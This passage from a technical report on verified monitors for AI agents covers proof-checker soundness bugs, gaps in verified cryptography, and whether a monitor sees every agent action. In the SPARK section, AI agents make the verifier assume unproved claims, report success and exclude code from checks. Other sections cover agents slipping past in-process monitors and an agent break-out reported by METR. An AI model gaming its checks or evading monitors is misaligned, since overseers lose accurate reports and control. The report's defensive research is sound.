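Kobeissi's study concerns software that people already use. It examines libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen, and reports 13 vulnerabilities. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. (The paper names the developer as CE Labs, a spin-off for cryptographic engineering that the company launched in June 2026, according to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026).)

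One of the nine flaws prevented some users of the messaging app Signal from decrypting messages, because two versions of the same code, written for different processors, ordered bytes differently. Another was in hpke-rs, which lacked a check that the published standard requires. The program must stop if a key exchange produces an all-zero secret, because an attacker can force this result and then predict the keys. Symbolic Software (2026), Kobeissi's company, points out that the fix takes a single comparison. A third flaw let one malformed message crash the whole process, because somebody had disabled the code that would have handled the error properly.

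Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises the paper's five types of failure. Each has an equivalent in the example monitor:

- Processor-specific instructions behave differently from the model in the proof. A monitor that computes file hashes with such instructions might get a different hash on one type of server, so that an approval given on one machine doesn't match the send on another.
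- The code that calls the verified functions leaves out a necessary check. The code that passes events to VeriMon, for instance, has to reject any whose time-stamps are out of order.
- The specification is consistent but omits something that users need. The original file rule doesn't mention the recipient.
- The code that joins verified parts together contains a simple slip, such as the wrong variable. A program might pass the name of the agent where the monitor expects the name of the file.
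- The specification or the proof is wrong, and the build system accepts it without a full check.

The last type is the most worrying because it lies on the verified side of the boundary, which people think is safe. The first example in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* comes from ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers by rounding them, and later decompresses them. To round correctly when dividing by *N*, a program adds *N*/2 before it divides and drops the remainder. Decompression divides by 2<sup>*d*</sup>, where *d* is the number of bits kept, so it should add 2<sup>*d*−1</sup>. The specification added 1,664 instead, which is the right number for compression. When *d* = 1, a compressed 0 should become (0 + 1) / 2, which rounds down to 0, but the specification gives (0 + 1,664)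 / 2 = 832.

A second specification left out an encryption step. The third fault was a false statement inside a proof, that every number in a certain list fits into one bit. The numbers have 12 bits. The fourth was in the specification of a signature method called ML-DSA, where Kobeissi found that the product of two numbers was defined as the first number multiplied by itself.

According to Symbolic Software, the false statement survived because libcrux's build system, by default, accepted the proofs of "slow" parts, which take a long time to check, without checking them. None of the project's automated scripts included the setting that turns these checks on. One document listed the part in question as fully verified, while a comment at the top of the code gave it a lower status.

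Nobody could have exploited the two specification errors in ML-KEM, because the Rust code was correct in both cases, although Kobeissi counts them among the four vulnerabilities. Nobody could have finished the proofs either, because correct code doesn't match a wrong specification. Symbolic Software is therefore mistaken to argue that finished proofs would only have shown that the code matched the wrong definition. The main fault was that the build skipped the proofs.

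Kobeissi also compared the libraries with AWS's verified cryptography and found the same types of failure in both. AWS handles them better, according to Red Sky Alliance's summary. AWS reruns the proofs automatically after every code change, keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platform, and states that it has verified only portions of its library.

### Cryspen's reply

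Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, answered the first findings a week after their publication. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, agrees that verified libraries have bugs, usually in their unverified parts. He gives figures for HACL\*, an older library he helped to build, whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. Its developers generated about 135,000 lines of code from verified sources and added 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years they twice found a mistake in a specification. Users found bugs in the unverified C more often, although it makes up only about 1% of the code.

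Bhargavan acknowledges two bugs in libcrux, one of them his own, and says both were in unverified code. He describes the library as young and only partly verified, and writes that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. Symbolic Software published its three counterexamples in response.

Whether they refute his claim depends on what counts as verified code. The claim may still be true if verified code means code whose proofs a computer has checked, because the build skipped the relevant proofs, but it is false if the term covers code that Cryspen's own documents listed as verified. The second meaning matters more in practice because customers can only go by the documents.

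The two sides also contradict each other about what Cryspen's automatic verification runs include. Bhargavan writes that Cryspen reruns verification automatically and accepts a change only after all the code has been reverified. Symbolic Software reports that the automatic runs never included the slow parts. Both companies work in public repositories, and Symbolic Software gives file names and line numbers, so outsiders can check which account is correct.

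Bhargavan's reply doesn't mention the faults found in hpke-rs, which lacked the check for zeros and had a counter that could return to zero and reuse values that must never repeat. Symbolic Software says it proposed fixes that Cryspen first closed and then adopted four days later, which suggests that Cryspen accepted the faults as real. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides strongly with Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan as later telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". Kobeissi isn't neutral either, since his company sells security services.

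Verification is still worthwhile despite these gaps. Apple verified its own implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) reports that the work exposed a missing step in an early version of the ML-DSA implementation. In rare cases the omission could have produced incorrect output, and conventional testing would probably not have caught it. Apple fixed it before release. Both Apple and Bhargavan recommend combining proofs with conventional methods.

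### How seL4 states its assumptions

The seL4 kernel is a good model for describing a boundary. Its proofs form a chain with three links:

1. The specification has certain security properties. One is integrity, which means that a program can't change data it has no permission to change. Another is confidentiality, which means that secrets don't leak from one program to another.
2. The C code does only what the specification allows.
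3. The binary, the code that the processor runs, does what the C code does.

People wrote the proofs for the first two links in Isabelle, and automated tools check the third for some processors. Together, the links show that if a property such as integrity holds for the specification, it also holds for the binary.

Suppose the company uses seL4 to run its monitor and an agent in separate compartments on one computer. If it sets the permissions correctly, the integrity proof implies that the agent can't alter the monitor's table of approvals. This holds under the assumptions that the seL4 project publishes:

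- The 340 or so lines of assembly code are correct. They mainly handle entering and leaving the kernel and direct access to hardware. They also manage the processor's caches, and the proof assumes that this has no effect on the kernel's behaviour.
- The 1,200 or so lines of boot code are correct. They put the kernel into its initial state, and the proof starts from there. If they got the initial state wrong, the theorem wouldn't apply to anything that followed. The project once proved an earlier version of this code correct against a detailed specification, so the gap isn't unavoidable.
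- No device overwrites memory it shouldn't. Many devices can write to memory without going through the processor, which engineers call direct memory access (DMA). The proof assumes that such devices are absent or well behaved.
- The processor leaks nothing through channels missing from the model. The developers know that this one is false, because the proof doesn't cover timing. A program might learn a secret by measuring how long some operation takes.

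A monitor that watches network traffic needs a network card, and these commonly use DMA. A faulty driver for the card could let incoming data overwrite the table of approvals, so the company must verify the driver. Timing matters less, because only the confidentiality proof depends on it and the table needs protection from changes rather than from readers. Timing would matter if the monitor also held the key that signs the audit log.

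The project's developers also acknowledge that their reasoning about virtual memory is weaker. Virtual memory keeps programs out of each other's memory, but it can also affect how the kernel accesses its own. The developers worked out by hand what conditions would prevent problems and then proved that the kernel meets them. The proof assistant can't check whether they missed a condition.

Any list of assumptions may have such gaps, but seL4's list is still far more useful to an evaluator than two documents that contradict each other on whether a proof is complete.

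### A mismatch between two correct parts

Mistakes can also arise between two parts that each work correctly. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) describes an example from Mashin, a system that checks an AI agent's actions before carrying them out. McCann proved in Rocq that no action in a mathematical model of Mashin reaches the outside world without passing these checks. The proof assumes that the running program, written in a different language, behaves like the model.

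To test that assumption, McCann wrote a more detailed specification of how Mashin decides whether to allow an action, and translated it by hand into a 148-line program. Tests then generated random actions and permissions and compared the program's decisions with Mashin's. The two disagreed on the 188th case, in which the agent tried to run a command and had the necessary permission. The specification allowed the command, but Mashin refused it.

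One part of Mashin required a permission called "compute.exec" to run a command. Another part listed all the permissions that exist, but its name for this one was "compute.code.execute". Mashin could not find "compute.exec" in the list, so it did not run the command. Tests of either part alone would have passed, because the list was internally consistent and the checking function worked as written. McCann fixed the problem by adding the missing name to the list.

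This mistake was inconvenient but not dangerous, because it blocked an action that should have gone ahead. The same kind of mismatch can be dangerous when a rule forbids something, as when the engineer in the previous section renamed Send to Upload but left the formula unchanged.

After the fix, McCann tested seven properties on 10,000 random cases each and found no more disagreements. For a single property, this gives 95% confidence that the two programs disagree on fewer than about 0.03% of cases generated the same way. But an agent looking for a gap wouldn't choose its actions at random. The model has only 14 kinds of action and 8 permissions, which gives 14 × 2<sup>8</sup> = 3,584 combinations for each level of trust. Testing all of them would be feasible for decisions about a single action.

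McCann's paper is also inconsistent about what the tests covered. McCann writes in several places that the tests compared the specification with the running system, but writes in the limitations section that they used a reference program and not the running system directly. McCann likens the evidence to that for seL4. This overstates the evidence in either case, because the seL4 team tested its specification and then also proved that the C code matches it.

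### Moving the boundary

Developers can extend the proof to cover more code, and AI has made this much cheaper. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that took 11.4 hours and about $467 in fees to write the internal specifications and proofs needed for full functional verification, without changing the code that runs. People still had to supply the top-level specifications and a library of trusted facts. The proofs cover only the portable version of the code, so they don't apply to servers that run the faster versions, which use special processor instructions.

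Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that a Google DeepMind team verified a compiled binary of Signal's library instead of its source code, so the result doesn't rely on the compiler. AI agents first defined in Lean how the processor's instructions, the memory and the operating system's services behave. They then produced 5.3 million lines of Lean to check the binary's instructions against those definitions. The result therefore depends on the definitions being correct. If one of them describes an instruction incorrectly, the proof may not hold for the real processor.

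*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists what reviewers of its verified code should examine: whether the specification is right, whether the proved properties are the right ones for this code, and which assumptions they depend on. Reviewers don't need to read the intermediate proof steps because Lean checks them. One of the proved properties is that the code never "panics", meaning that it never aborts because of an unexpected error. A company buying a monitor should ask for this property too, since it rules out one way for an agent to crash the monitor with a malformed event.

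The same paper assumes that other programs call the verified code correctly. In a monitor, the proof would therefore not cover the event parser or the code around it. A company could verify the parser as well, since parsing is a precise task. Proving that the paging service will deliver an alert would be much harder, because delivery depends on other companies' networks and on the recipient's phone. The practical alternative is to test the whole path regularly. Once a day, the company could have a test agent send a harmless file without approval and check that the right person receives the alert.

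## Trusting proof checkers, compilers and proofs written by AI

VeriMon's core is inside the verification boundary, but this helps the company only if Isabelle accepted no false step in the proof and the machine code on the company's server behaves like the verified definitions.

### Small kernels and large solvers

Isabelle and Lean each have a kernel, a small program that checks every step of every proof. (It is unrelated to operating-system kernels such as seL4.) *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration in Lean, explains that the kernel handles only a very simple language. The tools that search for proofs can be arbitrarily complicated because the kernel rechecks their proofs. A mistake in one of these tools wastes time but can't make the kernel accept a false statement.

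Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, instead turns a program and its specification into questions for z3, an automated solver. For the file rule, one question might be whether the monitor could ever allow a send when the latest approval of the file is more than 600 seconds old. If z3 answers "unsatisfiable", meaning this can never happen, Verus accepts that part of the code. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, points out that a "satisfiable" answer is easy to check because the solver can supply an example, but "unsatisfiable" comes with nothing to inspect. Researchers have found dozens of bugs that made z3 give wrong answers.

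A solver can reduce the need for trust by also producing a certificate, a proof of its answer that a simpler program can check. Suppose a problem has two yes-or-no facts, *x* and *y*, and four conditions:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

In a format called LRAT, two steps prove that no values of *x* and *y* meet all four conditions. The first step states that *x* must be true and cites conditions 1 and 2. If *x* were false, condition 1 would require *y* to be true and condition 2 would require it to be false. The second step states a contradiction and cites conditions 3 and 4, because when *x* is true, condition 3 requires *y* to be true and condition 4 requires it to be false. Each step lists the conditions it uses, so the checker never has to search. Certificates for real problems can run to several gigabytes, but the checker stays small enough to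 verify.

### Soundness bugs in Lean

A soundness bug is a mistake that lets a proof assistant accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is enough to make every statement provable, because any statement follows from a contradiction. An author who could prove "false" could also prove that a monitor meets the file rule's specification even if it never reports anything.

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found in the kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already get invalid proofs accepted in simpler ways. For proofs that may be dishonest, the developers recommend a separate tool called comparator, which the bug did not affect.

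Comparator did not protect against the next bug. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, after working on it with AI assistance. Both Lean and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted the disproof, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false". Lean's developers released a fix an hour after his report, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that nanoda did not share the kernel's bug, but that one proof can exploit unrelated bugs in two checkers. Kumar demonstrated this with a bug in nanoda that its developers have since fixed.

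In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) announced fixes for three more soundness bugs found through adversarial testing with AI. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent used one of them to write two different proofs of "false". Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, according to Machine Logic.

These bugs cast little doubt on VeriMon's proof. The people who wrote it had no reason to look for a hole in Isabelle, and a proof written in good faith is unlikely to exploit one by accident. The risk is greater when the proof is written by an AI system that developers reward for every accepted proof, because training could then favour any trick that exploits a bug. A second checker helps because a false proof would have to pass both.

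Even a perfect kernel shows only that a statement follows from the rules of its logic. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent logic strong enough for these proofs can't prove its own consistency. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* concludes that a safety proof always depends on at least one unproved assumption. In practice, mistakes in the tools are a more pressing concern than mistakes in the logic.

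### Added axioms and skipped checks

A proof assistant can also mark a claim as proved when its kernel never properly checked it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot of Lean marking an obviously nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct. The fault was in a low-level function that extracts substrings, not in the kernel.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an older bug in one of Lean's proof-search commands. The command could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked, and Lean did not show its usual warning about incomplete proofs.

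An author can get the same effect without any bug by adding an axiom, a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof. Some commands add axioms as a side effect. Lean's native_decide, for example, settles a question by compiling and running a program, then adds an axiom that the program's answer is right. This puts the whole compiler into the trusted computing base, and compiler bugs have led to proofs of "false".

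A company that buys a verified monitor should ask for the proof files and recheck them from scratch with an up-to-date version of the proof assistant. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. If one of those axioms is that the table of approvals is always correct, the vendor has assumed what it was supposed to prove.

### From the proved source to the running binary

The OCaml code that Isabelle generates from VeriMon's definitions still has to be compiled. Suppose the compiler wrongly treats the step that deletes approvals older than 600 seconds as having no effect, and removes it. Every approval would then last forever, although the proof would still be valid. Donaldson (2026) calls such bugs "particularly insidious" in compilers for verified code. Neither a review of the source code nor a proof about it can reveal them.

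The simplest response is to trust the compiler anyway, but even widely used compilers have bugs. Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs and compares the results from different compilers, has found hundreds in GCC and LLVM. The company can lower the risk with little extra work by making a second build. Isabelle can also export definitions in Standard ML, a related language with its own compilers, so the company could run both versions on the same traces and compare the verdicts.

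A verified compiler comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code does. The best-known example is CompCert, which compiles C. It has about 42,000 lines of Rocq, of which 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define the languages and 32,000 are the proof. CakeML provides a verified compiler for a language closer to OCaml, and researchers have also built a verified compiler from Isabelle to CakeML. Together, these two compilers could replace the code generator and the OCaml compiler for VeriMon. However, MonPoly's parsers and the code that connects them to VeriMon are in OCaml, so somebody would have to rewrite them or find a safe way to connect the two programs.

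The program might also run more slowly. Philipp compared two verified checkers for solver certificates. The one compiled with CakeML took about eight times as long as the one compiled with Rust's ordinary compiler, though the two probably differ in other ways.

The third option is to use an ordinary compiler and then prove that the binary it produced is equivalent to the source. This is a form of translation validation, which checks each run of a translator instead of proving the translator correct once. The seL4 project does this for some processors. Developers can keep a fast compiler, but they have to repeat the check after every build, and the check may fail even when the compiler made no mistake. The approach would probably be harder for VeriMon than for seL4, because the proof would also have to cover the runtime system that manages memory in an OCaml binary.

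Comparing two builds is probably enough for most companies to begin with. The unverified event parser is more likely than the compiler to cause wrong verdicts, so work on the parser will usually achieve more.

### What fuzzing has found in verification tools

To fuzz a solver, testers need random questions to which they already know the answers. Donaldson describes a method called semantic fusion, which starts from two easy problems such as "*x* > 0 and *x* > 1" and "*y* < 0 and *y* < 1". Both have solutions. The fuzzer introduces *z* = *x* + *y*, then replaces some copies of *x* with *z* − *y* and some copies of *y* with *z* − *x*:

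*x* > 0, *z* − *y* > 1, *z* − *x* < 0, *y* < 1

Any solution to the two original problems also solves the new, harder-looking one, so a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" has a soundness bug.

Fuzzers have found bugs in many kinds of verification tool:

- Csmith led to 50 fixes in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs. Frama-C in turn exposed mistakes in Csmith, which had generated some invalid test programs.
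- Equifuzz found soundness bugs in commercial tools that hardware companies use to check designs before approving them.
- *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026) lists issues that a fuzzer found in VerCors, a program verifier.

Several groups have also fuzzed the verifier and compiler for Dafny, the language of AWS's authorisation engine.

Small certificate checkers can fail too. Philipp found that drat-trim, a widely used checker, reads numbers with a leading zero in base 8, so it takes −010 to mean −8 instead of −10. In one test, this misreading made one condition contradict another, and drat-trim accepted a one-line proof that a solvable problem had no solution.

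Donaldson is not fully convinced that bugs in verification tools pose much real danger. He may well be right about honest authors, because fuzzers generate strange inputs that people rarely write. But anyone who accepts proofs from strangers has to expect them.

### Proof-carrying code

In proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s, a program arrives with a proof that it is safe, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for using software from an untrusted AI is a version of this idea.

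Researchers have recently applied this idea to Linux. A system called eBPF lets users run small programs inside the operating system's kernel, which first analyses each program and rejects any that it can't show to be safe. Some of the rejected programs are safe. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer, one after the other. If the first record takes *n* bytes, the program limits the second to 800 − *n*, so the two always fit. But the analysis tracks the range of each number separately. It calculates that the second record starts somewhere between 0 and 800 and is up to 800 bytes long, so the record might end at byte 1,600.

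With an extension called BCF, the kernel can request a proof that this will never happen. A solver outside the kernel produces the proof, and the kernel checks it. The proof for this example has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long.

BCF's checker was about 5,000 lines of unverified C, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. For some kinds of proof step, the checker read the premises and then accepted whatever conclusion the user had supplied. They showed that an attacker could forge a proof and get an unsafe program into the kernel. Their replacement, Keel, comes with a Lean proof that it accepts a certificate only if the safety condition holds. They also proved that Keel's running time and memory use grow at most linearly with the size of the input, which prevents attackers from overloading the kernel with proofs that take too much time or memory to check. Keel is 1.3 times as fast as the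 checker it replaces. Users must still trust the C compiler and the program that prints the verified code as C.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents must give a proof before every tool call. A program called the Airlock makes the call only if the proof shows that the call complies with an agreed contract. In the paper's main example, a travel agency's agent may commit at most €2,000 and may book only hotels rated 7 out of 10 or higher. When the agent tries to book a partner hotel that has no rating, it can't prove that the booking is allowed, so the Airlock blocks it.

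The Airlock writes the statement that the agent has to prove, because an agent that chose its own statement might prove something true but irrelevant. A solver can also prove the wrong statement by accident. Philipp found that a solver called Sundance ignored commands that withdraw a condition, so it sometimes proved that the wrong problem had no solution. A verified checker accepted one of these proofs because the proof was valid for the problem it described.

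Proofs from the agent would add little for the file rule, since a monitor can look up the latest approval itself. They are more useful for rules that are too complicated for a monitor to check immediately.

### When an AI writes the monitor, the specification and the proof

Suppose the company asks an AI system to write a new monitor, a specification and a proof that the monitor meets it. The proof assistant can check the proof, so the company doesn't need to read the monitor's code except to look for behaviour that the specification doesn't cover. For example, if the specification covers only the monitor's verdicts, the monitor could meet it and still copy every file name to an outside server.

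The company does have to judge the specification, including, as Donaldson stresses, every definition that the theorem's statement depends on. If the AI defined "approved" to cover every file, the theorem would be easy to prove but worthless. For VeriMon, these definitions are short enough to read in full.

An AI that writes the specification, the code and the proof can also make the same mistake in all three. If it treats an approval as lasting 600 minutes instead of 600 seconds, the specification and the code will agree, and the proof will succeed.

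### Security software written by AI in Ada/SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote and verified encryption software, network protocols and a messaging client in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for verification. The agents ran first on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8. A person chose the overall direction and reviewed the results, but the agents wrote all the code and proofs except for one module that people had written by hand.

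The collection contains 77,700 lines of code. GNATprove, SPARK's verifier, proved 49,280 claims about it, and Philipp ran 1,600 tests. For an encryption method called FrodoKEM, the agents needed about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. Philipp estimates that the agents reduced the human time needed by a factor of 20 to 40, but the estimate is based on a single comparison.

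Most of the proofs show less than the word "verified" suggests. GNATprove showed that the hash functions, the AES encryption code and the X25519 key-exchange method compute the right results. For the network protocols and the post-quantum methods, including FrodoKEM, it mostly showed only that the code has no run-time errors, such as reading past the end of an array.

Philipp describes four kinds of fault or gap that automatic proof did not deal with:

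- FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and its encoder packs the bits of a message into a list of numbers. The agent's encoder always put two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. Every proof succeeded, and so did the official tests for that size. The tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.
- The solvers couldn't settle two mathematical claims, one of them about the AES code. The agents proved both in Isabelle instead.
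- In the SSH protocol, both sides compute secret keys by hashing several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. Every proof succeeded and the connection appeared to open normally, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp tested the program against OpenSSH, an independent implementation.
- A program can return the right result and still leak a secret through the time it takes. Philipp used separate testing tools to look for such leaks.

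The two unsettled claims are the least worrying, because GNATprove reported them as unproved. Philipp calls the FrodoKEM fault a correct proof of a wrong specification, but the paper's summary lists only freedom from run-time errors for FrodoKEM. The more basic problem was therefore that nothing in the proof required the encoding to be correct. The SSH fault had the same cause. Two copies of the agent's SSH program would probably have communicated without trouble, because both would have swapped the same values. A monitor and a log reader written by the same AI could share a mistake in the same way.

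The agents also tampered with the checks. When one couldn't prove some claims about ML-KEM, it told GNATprove to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, agents excluded many pieces of code from verification. Some code, such as the code for network connections, has to stay outside the proof, so Philipp can't ban all exclusions, and a person has to review them.

### Verified checkers for untrusted solvers

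GNATprove relies on automated solvers, so a solver bug could make some of those 49,280 results wrong. In Philipp's November 2026 study, a solver's answer is accepted only if a verified checker accepts its certificate. AI agents, mostly running on Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. They built two checkers for almost every certificate format, one generated from Isabelle definitions and a faster one written in Rust and verified with Verus.

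Verus relies on z3, so the agents modified z3 to produce certificates. The checkers could then check the z3 answers that Verus had used to verify the checkers themselves. They certified all 3,726 answers from 20 Rust packages, including the three Rust checkers. All 20 packages came from Philipp's own projects, so this result doesn't show how well the method would work on other people's code. In a separate test with clingo, a solver for logic programs, both clingo checkers accepted proofs from 15,662 of 15,693 runs.

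The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, but a person has to review only about 5,100 lines of specifications. That is still far more work than reading a single rule for a monitor.

Independent review found serious mistakes that the agents' own tests had missed. A certificate shows that z3's result for a query is correct, but not that Verus generated the right query. The agents therefore wrote a formal description of one of Verus's internal languages, along with a program that checks the last step of the translation into z3 queries. This work failed four of its six reviews, although the checking program had reported complete success every time. In the fourth round, a reviewer found that two parts of the system divided the same text into symbols differently, and used this to make the system certify a false claim.

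Deliberately introduced faults revealed another gap. An early version of one checker still passed verification after it was changed to print "verified" for every proof it rejected. The proof covered the checker's decision but not the message it printed, so Philipp extended the proof to cover the choice of message. The example monitor has a similar weak point where it turns a verdict into an alert. The verified checkers withstood red-team tests, but the tests found gaps in the ordinary software that enforced the project's rules, which Philipp then fixed.

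The reviewers were mostly AI agents too, and nearly all of them used the same model as the agents whose work they reviewed. They worked separately but may still have had the same blind spots. Philipp suggests using a second family of models for part of the work.

Verus's earlier translation steps also remain trusted, and Philipp knows of three bugs there that let false claims pass. Certificates can't reveal these bugs, because z3 correctly solves the mistranslated problem it is given. The Isabelle checkers provide some protection, since they don't depend on Verus.

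## Whether the monitor sees every action

Suppose bot writes a script that uploads f1 to an outside web server. The company's software produces a Send event only when an agent uses the email tool, so the upload adds nothing to the trace. VeriMon reports no violation, which is correct for the trace it received. The fourth premise rules this out by requiring every relevant action to pass through the monitor, a property that security engineers call complete mediation.

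### Anderson's three requirements

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, even if some of them wrote malicious programs. James Anderson's answer was a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. He set three requirements for it:

1. The system must always invoke it.
2. Nobody can tamper with it.
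3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson argued that if a system suspends the checks for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves. One commercial operating system of the time switched off its memory checks while its supervisor program was running, so the supervisor counted as part of the mechanism. The supervisor and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

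VeriMon's theorem covers the monitor's verdicts on every trace, so it helps with the third requirement but not the first two. The theorem would still be true if nobody had connected the monitor to an agent, or if the agent could stop the monitor at any time. Other proofs about monitors have the same limitation. For example, Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the risk of each action, but they assume that an attacker can't bypass or disable the monitor.

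### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

Many safety checks for agents are libraries that run inside the agent's own process. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, points out that the agent's code then controls whether they are called and has the same privileges as they do, so it can undo any defence they contain. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains why putting the rule in the agent's prompt is no better: the rule reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it should control, and that text can override it. The check has to be outside the model and cover every path from the agent to the outside world.

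Son's system shows how difficult the second part is. It is an experimental operating system whose kernel checks the tool calls that agents make through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Son listed 59 paths by which an agent could reach the rest of the system. The check covers 43, and another ten are read-only or touch nothing that needs protection. The remaining six reach protected resources without a check, and Son plans to close them later. Son has withdrawn the claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that there were 123 paths and all were checked.

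Publishing the six gaps makes the result more useful to an evaluator, but the list can contain only paths that somebody thought of. The system also does badly on Anderson's third requirement, because its kernel has about 194,000 lines of code, far more than seL4. Son acknowledges that an attacker who exploited a flaw in the kernel could compromise the check directly.

### A lemma about credentials

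A company can take away a bot's ability to cause a given effect and give that ability only to a program that always reports each action before taking it. The company then doesn't have to predict every script the bot might write. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) turns this idea into a lemma. In its design, a Gateway allows or blocks each action, an Effector carries out the allowed ones, and a Recorder keeps a signed, tamper-evident log.

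In the running example, VeriMon would make the Gateway's decisions and the Effector would be the company's mail program, the only program with the password for the outgoing mail server. Bot can ask the mail program to send f1 but can't log in to the server itself. The lemma has four assumptions:

1. Making a lasting change inside a declared boundary requires the Effector's credentials.
2. Before each change, the Effector sends an event to the Recorder and waits for a signed acknowledgement.
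3. No other credentials can make such a change.
4. Nobody has compromised the Recorder's signing key.

The conclusion is that every change *m* inside the boundary has a corresponding event *e* with

Seal(*e*) < Commit(*m*)

which means that the Recorder sealed the event in the log before the change took effect.

To see why, take any email that left through the mail server. By assumptions 1 and 3, the mail program sent it. By assumption 2, the mail program had already received an acknowledgement. By assumption 4, the acknowledgement was genuine, so the Recorder had sealed an event. None of these steps depends on what bot does. The mail server will refuse a connection from any script bot writes.

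*Proof of Execution* is a preprint from April 2026 by two employees of a company, AlphaBitCore, and it offers a one-sentence proof sketch of the lemma with no machine-checked version. The argument is simple enough to check by hand, but the assumptions need more care than the paper gives them:

- Assumptions 1 and 3 concern which credentials work, not who has them. If bot finds a copy of the mail password, both assumptions still hold as worded, yet bot can send files without the mail program. Rhodes and Kang do say that a leaked credential breaks the lemma, so they evidently also assume that only the Effector holds its credentials. A proof assistant would have forced them to write this down.
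- Assumption 2 requires an event but not an accurate one. A mail program that reports f1 and attaches f2 meets it. Somebody therefore has to verify the mail program, although that is far easier than verifying everything bot might run.
- The event comes first, so a crash at the wrong moment leaves a record of an email that nobody sent.

The paper's main theorem limits the probability that its checking program accepts a run that broke one of the system's guarantees. Apart from negligible terms for forged signatures and hash collisions, the limit is

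ε<sub>tc</sub> + ε<sub>dep</sub> + ε<sub>clock</sub>

The first term is the probability that an action is missing from the trace. The other two cover undeclared inputs and faulty clocks. Better cryptography can't reduce any of them, because they depend on how well the company looks after its passwords, software and clocks.

Rhodes and Kang also tested a prototype on one computer. In 10,000 trials, they inserted writes that had skipped the Gateway, and the checking program rejected every one. It could reject them only because they were in the trace. Rhodes and Kang accept that these tests confirm the mechanism but don't establish security.

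### Effects that need no credential

Exclusive credentials don't stop the upload at the start of this section. A web server can accept files from strangers, so bot doesn't need a password to send one there. The company must also isolate bot so that its only route to the outside is through a program that the monitor controls.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Its three channels to the outside are a shared working folder, the network and the terminal where the user types tasks. The monitor is outside the virtual machine. Tool calls and scripts reach it as the same kinds of file operation and network request, so the agent can't evade the monitor by writing a script instead of calling a tool.

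Hempel and colleagues claim three guarantees even against a fully malicious agent. Every effect passes the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. They argue for these on paper, from three assumptions:

- The channels that the monitor controls are the only ones. This excludes escapes from the virtual machine and covert channels, such as signalling through the timing of permitted actions.
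- The provider of the agent's language model doesn't collude with the attacker. The monitor logs traffic to the provider but always releases it. If bot reads the customer list, the text can therefore go to the provider without anyone's approval. Running the model inside the virtual machine removes this assumption.
- The host computer and the monitor work correctly.

Hempel and colleagues criticise monitors at the tool interface for assuming complete mediation instead of providing it. Their own first assumption is also a form of complete mediation, but it is much easier to check because an evaluator has to examine the configuration of only one virtual machine. To check that a tool-level monitor is complete, the evaluator would have to establish that no tool or script can do anything undeclared. A verified kernel such as seL4 could support part of the separation with a proof.

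On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads, KAIROS cut the attackers' success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. This result is weak evidence about isolation, because AgentDojo's simulated tools gave agents no boundary to cross and the researchers passed the tool calls to the monitor through an adapter. Isolation needs its own tests, because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

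### When an event doesn't reveal the effect

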